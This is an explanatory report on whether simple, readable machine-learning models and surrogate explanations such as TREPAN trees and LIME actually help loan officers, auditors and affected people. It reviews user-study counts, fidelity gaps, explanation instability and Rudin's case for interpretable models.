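# Do Simple, Readable Machine-Learning Models Help the People Who Use Them?

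## The criticism and the terms it uses

Explainable AI is machine-learning research that tries to make predictive models understandable to people. Much of it relies on simplicity. Some researchers build models small enough to read, while others keep a complicated model and produce a simpler account of its behaviour. Both groups expect the result to help somebody, such as a doctor, an engineer or a person refused a loan. Researchers in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers, object that explainable-AI researchers seldom check whether it does.

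A bank might score loan applications with a neural network that takes in several hundred features (pieces of input information, such as income or the number of late payments) and outputs a probability that the applicant will default. The network is a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated, as here, or because its owner keeps it secret. The loan officer sees only the score. The bank's data team then trains a decision tree to reproduce the network's outputs and gives it to the officer. The tree is a one-page chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "approve" or "refuse".

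The tree is a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate a black box. This one imitates the network for all applicants, while other surrogates imitate a black box only for cases similar to a particular one. Surrogates are a form of post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. With the tree, the officer can now tell an applicant that people with high debts and two recent late payments usually fail. But the network may have refused this particular applicant for other reasons. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. If the tree's fidelity is 90%, it disagrees with the network on one application in ten, and on the other nine the two may reach the same output in different ways. The chart also does not show whether the network's score is right, which is what the officer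 most needs to know before signing.

The bank could instead have trained a short tree on its repayment records and scored applicants with that. Such a model is interpretable by construction, meaning that its designers restrict its form so that people can read the model that makes the predictions. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) write *e* = *f* for a model of this type, where *f* is the predictive model and *e* is the method that explains it. A surrogate for all inputs is a second model, trained to match the outputs of *f* regardless of how *f* produces them.

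Practical users are people who have a job to do with a model or its output, and they fall into three groups. The loan officer belongs to the first, decision-makers. Developers and auditors are the second, and they want to find faults in the model before it does damage. The applicant belongs to the third, people affected by the decision, and may never see the model. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton writes that a refused applicant could use the reasons for the refusal to strengthen the next application or contest a decision that rests on a false premise. A chart that suits the officer may not help the applicant do either.

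### The 2018 criticism

In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) raised the objection against both surrogates, the simpler models made from black boxes, and mathematically interpretable models. They wrote that work on both makes significant contributions but tends to "neglect the human side of the explanations" and the question of whether people can use them in real situations. They presented a research agenda as well as a finding, and used their own field's main conference to urge the field to take the lead.

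Their evidence is a map of the literature. They started with 104 papers chosen from their own knowledge and 261 from a keyword search, and cut these to 289 core papers on explanation. They then collected 12,412 papers that cite the core. In the resulting network, two core papers are close together when many later papers cite both. For a second analysis, they labelled the topics of the core papers' abstracts by hand and ran a topic model on the citing papers' abstracts and the paragraphs containing the citations. A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

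Abdul and colleagues found that research on intelligent systems, such as recommenders, smart homes and context-aware devices, strongly emphasized testing with real users and realistic scenarios. Researchers in interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness appeared to validate their work mainly on commonly available datasets. Yet interpretable machine learning more often addressed medicine and finance, where the stakes are higher than in the consumer applications that intelligent-systems researchers mostly built. Abdul and colleagues also found the newer work poorly connected to cognitive psychology and to the explanation research of the expert-systems era. They credited studies in their own field that had shown the value of explanations to users of classical classifiers.

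This kind of map is good at showing which fields read each other's work but much weaker at showing who tests what. Abdul and colleagues did not code each paper as tested or untested, so they give no percentage. Their topic model covered 6,597 citing abstracts, about half the citing papers, and could easily miss a user study that an abstract doesn't mention. They also named the topics themselves and acknowledge that their hand-picked core may have introduced a bias. A lack of tests doesn't show that simple models are unhelpful, since they could be helping loan officers every day without anyone having measured it.

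Abdul and colleagues cite three works to support the charge of neglect. In the earliest, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton observed that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning", even though many researchers call their models interpretable. People who call a model transparent may mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each input and parameter makes intuitive sense, or that the training procedure has known properties. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Training a linear model leads to a provably unique solution, but nobody can hold a model with thousands of features in mind. Its weights can also mislead. The association between vaccination and flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton concluded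 that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because any of them can be too large for a person to follow.

If the word has no fixed meaning, a claim to it needs some kind of test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Loan officers would judge actual applications with and without the tree. A test in which people make the real judgement with the model's help is a decision task.
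- Human-grounded evaluation keeps real people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. A common version is the simulation task, in which a person sees the model or its explanation and an input, and predicts what the model will output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as sparsity, the use of few features, rules or terms.

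Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted evaluation without people in some cases. It is inexpensive, and they thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated a type of model. They also allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They worried that researchers were skipping the validation. Researchers would declare a type of model interpretable on a basis that Doshi-Velez and Kim summed up as "you'll know it when you see it", then publish better algorithms for fitting it. Sparsity can't be used to compare a model with few features against one that relies on few example cases, or to tell which would serve a loan officer better.

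*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) is about what people want from an explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most explainable-AI researchers relied on their own intuition instead. People ask contrastive questions, such as why the bank refused a loan rather than granting it. They expect to hear one or two of the many causes, and find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless a cause explains it. They also explain things in conversation, fitting the account to what they think the listener already believes. The loan officer's tree does reasonably well on contrast, since one can compare the applicant's path with the nearest path that ends in approval. It does worse on the other points, because it lists every condition on the path, gives associations instead of causes, and is the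 same chart for everyone. However, Miller's evidence is about people explaining things to people, so experiments are needed to find out how far it applies to charts and points tables.

### How many papers test with people

Nauta and colleagues later quantified what Abdul and colleagues had mapped, by examining 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Measurement without users became somewhat more common over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%. Some authors skipped measurement because they considered their model inherently interpretable, an assumption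 Lipton had questioned.

The most quoted figure is much lower, and it is probably wrong. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They searched the titles and abstracts for terms that suggest human testing, read the 253 papers that matched, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had run some kind of human evaluation. But they searched for words such as "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", and did not include "study". A paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 40 participants", and used none of the other phrases, would have counted as untested.

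*Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found. The two searches drew on different pools, so 607 cannot simply replace 128, but the gap suggests a large undercount. Suh and colleagues considered that their search might be off by a factor of ten and pointed out that the share would still be only 7%.

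The newest count comes from a position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026). They had a language model answer 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, starting with the 2023 meetings. About 11% of the papers claimed a user study, while 77% proposed a new method. In smaller samples from two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing, the share with user studies was 19% to 20%. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, a small check, but adequate for a rough proportion.

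The conference counts suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of papers test with people in any form. The counts cover different conferences and use different methods, so they cannot establish a decline since 2020, but they show no sign of improvement either. None of them separates out the simple models this report is about. About half the papers in the 2026 count claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction, but only about 16% studied anything other than neural networks. Most of that half must therefore concern neural networks with some readable component, so the count is weak evidence about short rule lists or points tables.

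The existing studies are often poor. Pičulin and colleagues found that most lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, and that the participants and settings were very different from real users and settings. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted as tested, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable. The reliance on intuition that Miller described has also continued. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI (2022)*, a survey of 97 papers with human evaluations, found that the papers used hardly any insights from the cognitive or social sciences.

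There is a reasonable case for leaving people out of some evaluations. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes a strict version of this argument. It holds that once researchers fix their premises, a model's degree of interpretability is a formal property, which they can check by analysis or measurement without a user study. Nauta and colleagues report a further objection, that user studies favour simple explanations that match what people already expect over those that reflect a network's behaviour more accurately. Both points hold for the properties they concern. Researchers do not need to ask loan officers whether a tree has seven questions or agrees with a network in 90% of cases. But *The Standard Interpretable Model* also lets the choice of premises, and the way a model's behaviour is communicated, vary with the user and the task, and it assigns those parts to user studies or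 qualitative research. A claim that the tree helps the officer also needs that kind of research.

People who work with interpretable models mostly believe that the models help. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners. Of the nine who had used only interpretable models in a recent project, seven said that this had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. Three of the nine had also found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. The survey was small, its respondents were volunteers and mostly academics, and only about a quarter of them had non-experts in mind as an audience.

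### From a simple model to a better outcome

The claim that simplicity helps users combines several claims, each building on the one before. Someone makes a simple model that is accurate enough to use or, if it is a surrogate, close enough to the black box. A user reads the model and understands it correctly. The user then makes a better decision than they would have without it. That decision improves the outcome; for example, the bank makes fewer bad loans or turns away fewer people who would have repaid.

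Each of these links can hold while the next one fails. An officer may follow every branch of the tree correctly and still approve a bad loan because the tree is wrong about that applicant. An officer may also judge the applicant well, but a manager may overrule the decision. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers* reports that a review of 107 experimental user studies found no clear account of how explanations, users' perceptions and real-world outcomes connect. The links also differ from one user to another. For a developer, the decision is usually how to repair the model, and the desired outcome is fewer faults. An applicant has to decide whether to contest the refusal, change something and reapply, or give up, and cannot decide well if the bank doesn't share its reasons.

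## Approximating a black box with a simpler model

A surrogate is worth reading only if its outputs closely match those of the black box. Researchers can build one without looking inside the black box, by submitting inputs, recording the outputs and fitting a simple model to the pairs. The bank's data team could do this with the loan network, which will return a score for any applicant the team makes up.

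### One tree for all cases

An early method called TREPAN shows the steps clearly. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used it to turn neural networks into decision trees:

1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their true labels with the network's outputs.
2. Start with a tree of one node. To choose which node to split next, calculate reach × (1 − fidelity) for each one. Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity here covers only those cases. The highest product marks the node where a new question could add most agreement.
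3. Collect at least 1,000 cases for that node. If the training examples run short, invent cases that meet every condition on the path to the node, and run the network on them.
4. Pick the question that best separates the network's classes. It may take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
5. Stop splitting a node once nearly all its cases fall in one class, and stop the whole tree at 15 questions.

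Step 3 gives TREPAN its advantage over ordinary tree-building algorithms, which divide a fixed set of records at each question and so have only a few left for choosing the lowest questions. TREPAN can generate as many cases as it needs. On four datasets, Craven and Shavlik's trees matched the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. They also predicted the true answers more accurately than trees trained directly on the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the extracted tree 81.8% and a conventional tree 71.0%.

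Surrogates do not always have this advantage. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict quantities and found that some surrogates closely matched a network but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than linear models trained directly on the data. A surrogate can therefore closely match an accurate model without keeping what makes it accurate.

TREPAN also draws each feature separately when it invents cases, so it could produce unrealistic ones, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of mortgage payments. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) first fit a blend of several bell-shaped distributions to the training inputs and draw new cases from it. Much like TREPAN, their algorithm then samples cases that satisfy the conditions on a path, labels them with the black box, and splits the node where a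 question separates the labels best, until the tree reaches a chosen size. It achieved higher fidelity than a standard tree algorithm in all twelve of their additional comparisons, though sometimes by very little.

### A model for one case

A loan officer usually considers one applicant at a time, and a single tree for all applicants may be too coarse for that. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a local surrogate called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many altered versions of the applicant's record, runs the black box on each, and fits a short weighted sum of features to the outputs. Versions that resemble the real applicant count for more in the fit. The officer would see perhaps five features, each with a weight for or against refusal.

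For a case *x*, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the black box and *g* comes from a family that people can potentially read, such as linear models. The other terms work as follows:

- πₓ is the proximity weighting. An altered case *z* gets the weight exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²), where D is its distance from *x*. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and so what counts as "near".
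- L is the loss, which measures how badly *g* imitates *f* around *x*. For each altered case, LIME squares the difference between the two outputs and multiplies it by the proximity weight, then adds up the results. A mismatch close to the applicant therefore costs more than one far away.
- Ω is the complexity penalty. It could be the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear model. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit of *K* features, with no penalty up to the limit and an infinite one beyond it.

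Both methods use complexity as a stand-in for what a reader can understand. The limits of 15 questions for TREPAN's trees and *K* features for LIME's lists were set by hand. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure", so they counted the nodes and symbols in each tree and argued from the counts that their trees were as comprehensible as the alternatives. Ribeiro and colleagues defined Ω as a measure of "complexity (as opposed to interpretability)". They suggested that *K* could depend on how much the user can handle, but kept it constant and left varying it to future work. The complexity penalty is the same for five features that a loan officer knows well as for five that mean nothing to that officer.

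Testing surrogates with people can show that size is a misleading measure of how easy they are to understand. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students questions about two surrogates of a model that predicts diabetes risk, a tree with 31 nodes and a much smaller rule list. The students did as well or better with the tree. When asked which part of the model mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from the rule list. A penalty on size alone would have favoured the rule list. However, the students had a background in machine learning, and they were answering questions about the surrogates rather than making decisions about patients.

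### What fidelity hides

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, or how closely its predictions match the black box's on a set of test cases. Fidelity doesn't measure whether those predictions are correct, so a surrogate that copies every prediction, including the mistakes, scores 100%. Because the score is an average, it can also be high even when the surrogate matches the black box poorly on some kinds of cases.

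In an invented example, a bank approximates its neural network with a decision tree. It tests the tree on 1,000 applicants, of whom the network approved 850 and refused 150. The tree matches the network's decision for 920 applicants. Of the 80 disagreements, 60 are among the 150 applicants the network refused.

| Network's output | Tree approves | Tree refuses | Total | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
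| Approve | 830 | 20 | 850 | 98% |
| Refuse | 60 | 90 | 150 | 60% |
| All applicants | 890 | 110 | 1,000 | 92% |

The data team can report an overall fidelity of 92%, but fidelity is only 60% for the refused applicants, who most need an explanation. If the officer looks up one of the 60 refused applicants the tree gets wrong, the path ends in "approve", so the tree gives no reason for the refusal. The overall figure is less impressive than it looks, since a tree that approved everyone would score 85%.

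Gaps like this occur with real data, though researchers have mostly looked for them between demographic groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues tested four explanation methods on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. The gaps were largest when the black box was a neural network predicting which law students would pass the bar exam. LIME's fidelity for the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 21 percentage points below its average. The shortfall was 11.5 points for a tree that imitated the network on all cases and 13.5 for a generalised additive model, which sums one curve per feature. On the patient and defendant data the shortfalls were mostly around one point or less, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the data and the black box. A second audit, *Fairness via Explanation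 Quality* (2022), also found that some explanation methods were more prone to group disparities than others.

The gaps tended to widen when Balagopalan and colleagues allowed LIME fewer features, and sometimes widened for trees too. Making the surrogate simpler can therefore make it less faithful for particular people, even if its average fidelity barely changes. Retraining LIME with extra weight on its errors narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets but did not close them. Cynthia Rudin has objected that a post-hoc explanation without perfect fidelity is wrong for some cases, and Balagopalan and colleagues add that those cases may belong disproportionately to one group.

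### Different stories about the same model

A surrogate can also change when the black box has not. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to random variation in its altered cases because of the proximity weights, but according to *Green LIME* (2025), instability is the most frequent criticism of the method. Each run fits a new random set of altered cases, and two runs for the same applicant can conflict. For *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), researchers ran LIME 20 times on each patient's case to get consistent results. Repetition averages out the random variation, but someone still has to choose the width of the neighbourhood. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists that choice among LIME's weaknesses, along with sampling that ignores how features depend on one another.

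Trees have a similar problem, because a different question near the top changes everything below it. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) describes an algorithm that estimates, at each split, whether a fresh batch of invented cases would lead to the same question, and generates more cases until that is very likely. This can take an enormous number of cases when two questions are almost equally good. Zhou and colleagues suspected that many existing surrogate trees reflected the particular sample more than the black box. Bastani and colleagues checked their own method by extracting ten trees from one diabetes model and comparing them in pairs. With 2,000 sampled cases, 52% of the corresponding nodes were identical, and with 20,000, 67% were. The figures for an older method were 22% and 25%. The test is strict, since a slightly different age cut-off counts as a different node,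 but even in the best trees a third of the questions differed.

Better sampling can't remove all of the variation, because several surrogates may fit the black box about equally well. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, made sets of 5,000 slightly different surrogates for models trained on census data. Even in the sets that stayed closest to the original, between 20% and 100% of individuals got conflicting predictions from different surrogates. The range is so high partly because one differing prediction among 5,000 is enough to count as a conflict. The most divergent surrogate differed from the reference surrogate on no more than 10% of people. These surrogates were neural networks, so the numbers may not apply to readable trees. But more than one surrogate of any type can fit a limited number of queries, and *Interpretable and Explainable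 Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give entirely conflicting accounts of which features matter. For example, an applicant might blame late payments after reading one tree, but debt after reading another that is just as faithful.

### Misleading people with a faithful surrogate

If many surrogates fit equally well, whoever makes the explanation can choose among them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how much that choice could mislead people. They used a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model ought to use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

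Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, relying on race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. They made it a readable set of rules so they could show it to some participants and treat it as a black box for the rest. They also generated three rule-based explanations of it, with fidelities between 97% and 99%. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

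Only 9.1% of those who saw the model itself said yes. The share was 10% among students whose explanation included race, gender and the two wanted features (jail terms and missed court dates). It rose to 70% when the explanation included none of these four features, and to 88% when it included jail terms and missed court dates but not race or gender. All the participants had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

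Each group had only about ten people, all students answering a single yes-or-no question, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the difference between roughly one in ten and more than two in three is hard to attribute to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani chose the features to mislead, so this is evidence of what a vendor with something to hide could do. It doesn't show how often an honest data team would mislead people by accident. That could happen by the same mechanism, because other features in the bail data carry enough information about race and gender for a set of rules to reproduce the model's outputs without mentioning either.

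Higher fidelity would not solve this. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove it with an example in which two features are always equal in the data. The black box uses the forbidden feature and the surrogate uses the acceptable one, so the two models match on every real case and fidelity is 100%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes newer surrogates that must match the black box on every possible input in some region, including combinations that never occur in the data. If that region included cases where the two features differ, such a surrogate could not substitute one feature for the other. But Craven and Shavlik had already noted that describing a network with high fidelity may take a very large tree, and the officer would then again have a model too big to read.

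Lakkaraju and Bastani tried an easier approach with six other students, letting them explore several explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and the approach relies on users knowing what to ask.

### What a simpler explanation costs

Some of these faults come from trying to explain a complicated model briefly. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues examined what other properties simpler explanations have. They studied text classifiers, using 24 versions of a language model called BERT, and explanations that give each word in a text a weight. They measured simplicity by entropy, −Σ *w* log₂ *w*, where *w* is each word's share of the total weight. They counted an explanation as simple if its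 entropy was low, which happens when a few words carry nearly all the weight.

Three annotators compared pairs of explanations. They largely agreed on which was simpler, with correlations between annotators of 0.84 to 0.92, but agreed much less on which emphasised the right words (0.21 to 0.35). Judging an explanation simpler correlated only weakly with finding it apt (0.29) or easy to make sense of (0.27).

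Sinha and colleagues also found that, on all four datasets, the best-performing classifiers produced more complex explanations than the worst. A team that selects models for simple explanations may therefore end up with a weaker model. Explanations were not reliably more complex for texts that people disagreed about, so in the bank's case, the officer could not tell from a short explanation whether an application was borderline. The poster for the paper advises researchers to avoid optimising explanations for simplicity, but a study of word-weight explanations with three annotators is thin evidence for such broad advice. The results do suggest that a penalty like LIME's Ω is a poor substitute for asking readers.

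### When an approximation is good enough

Defenders of surrogates can reply that a simplified model is useful even if it leaves out most of the original. In one good example, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers and would have failed outside this dataset.

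Bastani and colleagues had a similar success. Their tree classed older patients with high cholesterol as low risk for diabetes if they had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who might have advised them on their risk. The records supported this explanation, since such patients had a higher risk of diabetes if they had no previous visit. A clinic that used the model to decide who should get preventive care could have passed over people who needed it.

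In both cases the surrogate gave the researchers a suspicion, which they then checked against the data. An error in the surrogate would have wasted some of their time. The reply holds in situations like these, where the user wants a lead or a broad picture, knows roughly how faithful the surrogate is for the cases in question, and can look at the black box or the data before acting. The reply also depends on what "useful" means. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) adapts the old saying about models, but counts an explanation as useful if adding it to a model's inputs supports accurate prediction. It leaves perceived usefulness to future work, so it offers little support for giving surrogates to loan officers.

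The reply fails when somebody has to act on the surrogate's account of a particular case and can't check it. A bank manager who wants to know what broadly drives approvals could learn a good deal from the 92% tree. An officer who used it to write refusal letters would have no reasons for 60 of the 150 applicants, and might give wrong reasons to some of the other 90, since the tree can reach the same output as the network in a different way. An auditor could not treat the absence of race from the tree as evidence that the network ignores race. Zhou and colleagues point out that the bank could avoid this difficulty by retiring the network and scoring applicants with the tree. The tree would then accurately describe how each prediction is made, even if chance played a part in its shape.

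## Building a model that is simple from the start

A bank that replaces its network with a readable model no longer has to worry about fidelity, but it must find a readable model that predicts well enough. For tables of records like the bank's, the main candidates are scoring systems, rule lists or small trees, and generalised additive models.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds small whole-number points for a few features and converts the total into a risk estimate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces the idea to a 1928 parole model that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Physicians have since developed hundreds of scoring systems for medicine.

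The bank's version might look like this invented example:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more late payments in the past year | +2 |
| Monthly debt payments above 40% of income | +1 |
| Less than one year in the current job | +1 |
| Savings that cover three months of repayments | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

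Suppose an applicant has made three late payments this year, spends 45% of income on debt, has held the same job for six years and has four months of repayments in savings. The officer can work out without a computer that the total is 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 2 points, which means a 27% risk of default. The officer can also see that if the applicant paid off enough debt to bring the payments down to 35% of income, the total would drop to 1 and the risk to 12%.

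An algorithm can choose the features and the points from data. RiskSLIM, by Berk Ustun and Rudin, takes the features of past borrowers and whether each one defaulted, and looks for the points that minimise

(1/*n*) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)) + λ × (number of non-zero *b*ⱼ), where *s*ᵢ = *b*₀ + Σⱼ *b*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ

- *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if feature *j* applies to borrower *i*, and 0 if it does not.
- *b*ⱼ is the number of points for feature *j*, a whole number from −10 to 10. Most features end up with 0 points and drop out of the table.
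- *b*₀ is a constant that shifts the total. In the invented table it is −3, so the applicant with 2 points has *s* = −1, and the risk is 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), or 27%.
- *y*ᵢ is +1 if the borrower defaulted and −1 if the borrower repaid. The first part of the formula is the prediction loss, which grows when the model gives a low probability to what really happened. A borrower with a 27% risk adds 0.31 to the sum after repaying and 1.31 after defaulting.
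- λ is the price of a feature. If λ is 0.01, a fifth feature enters the table only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01.

Restricting the weights to whole numbers makes the best table hard to find. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights is quicker, but Rudin reports that this tends to give inaccurate models. RiskSLIM can find the best table, or one close to it, within minutes if the number of features is moderate. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to do this by hand.

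### Rule lists and small trees

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. The user starts at the top and stops at the first one that fits. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following list from Florida records, to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
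3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the sum of the share of training cases that the rule list gets wrong and λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, each rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Older tree-building algorithms add one condition at a time and then prune, without searching for the best tree overall. Rudin complains that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS finds the list that minimises its objective, using theorems to rule out most candidates without trying them. On the Florida data this took less than a minute. Similar algorithms exist for small trees.

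The user sees a prediction and the rule that produced it. Unlike the points table, this list gives no risk figure. A 23-year-old and a 24-year-old who each have three prior offences get opposite predictions, and the list does not show that either case was close to the cutoff.

### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model replaces points with curves. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write it as

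*f*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

where each *x* is the value of one feature and each *g* is a curve learned from the data. The usual fitting method rewards curves that match the data and penalises rough ones, so that they don't follow every quirk in the records. When the outcome is yes or no, the model converts the sum into a probability, much as a scoring system does. Newer versions build the curves in other ways. According to *FlagGAM* (2026), explainable boosting machines (EBMs) build them from many small trees, and neural additive models use a neural network for each feature.

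The officer would see one graph per feature. The graph for number of late payments might rise steeply until the third late payment and then level off, which a points table with a single cut-off can't show. For any one applicant, the officer could list how much each feature raised or lowered the score.

However, a purely additive model cannot capture a case where high debt is dangerous only for people in new jobs. Many EBMs therefore add terms for pairs of features, which the user sees as contour plots. With these terms included, nobody can do the sum by hand, and a model with 30 features has 30 graphs in addition to the contour plots.

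### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models like these and not on black boxes with explanations attached. Her first argument is that if an explanation were completely faithful to the black box, "one would not need the original model in the first place", since the explanation could replace it. An explanation that people need in addition to the black box must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of cases to distrust.

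Rudin also gives a real example of a surrogate that may rely on different features from the black box. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling surrogates like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

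This part of the argument is strongest against surrogates, which Rudin mostly means by "explanations". A narrower statement about a black box can be entirely true without replacing the model. For example, the bank can rerun its network to check that it would have approved an applicant with $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects to such statements instead because the smallest change that would reverse a decision varies from person to person, and knowing it doesn't help anyone weigh information that the model lacks.

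Second, she calls it a myth that a more readable model is necessarily less accurate. She finds that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well when the data are structured, carefully prepared, and have meaningful features, such as age or number of late payments. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

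Rudin also offers a reason to expect that accurate simple models exist in many fields. When data is limited, many different models are usually nearly as accurate as the best one. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a theory and admits that the simple model may be hard to find. The bank could then choose among models, although, as with surrogates, two equally good points tables could treat the same applicant differently.

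A readable model's explanation is faithful by definition, because it is the calculation itself. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. They could see this at once in a published points table. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

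Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more computation and expertise, and that companies can earn more by keeping a model secret. She therefore proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators forbid a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem.

Rudin calls interpretability "a domain-specific notion" that no single definition can cover, a point critics of simple models sometimes overlook. She says an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it either "useful to someone" or consistent with what is known about how the domain works. Sparsity helps in some domains and not in others, so the model's builders need domain experts to help define what would make it interpretable. This partly answers Lipton's objection that a rule list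 is not readable merely because it is a rule list, as well as the complaint that the field ignores users.

But because of the "or" in Rudin's definition, a model can qualify by respecting what experts know about the domain, even if nobody has found it useful. The evidence she gives for her example models is their accuracy and small size.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on 430 datasets, and found that neither was consistently more accurate. The networks tended to be more accurate on datasets with more records and features, though this advantage narrowed over the years. They counted datasets with as few as 2,800 records as large. Results within the same paper were very similar, which suggests that each team's modelling choices mattered a great deal.

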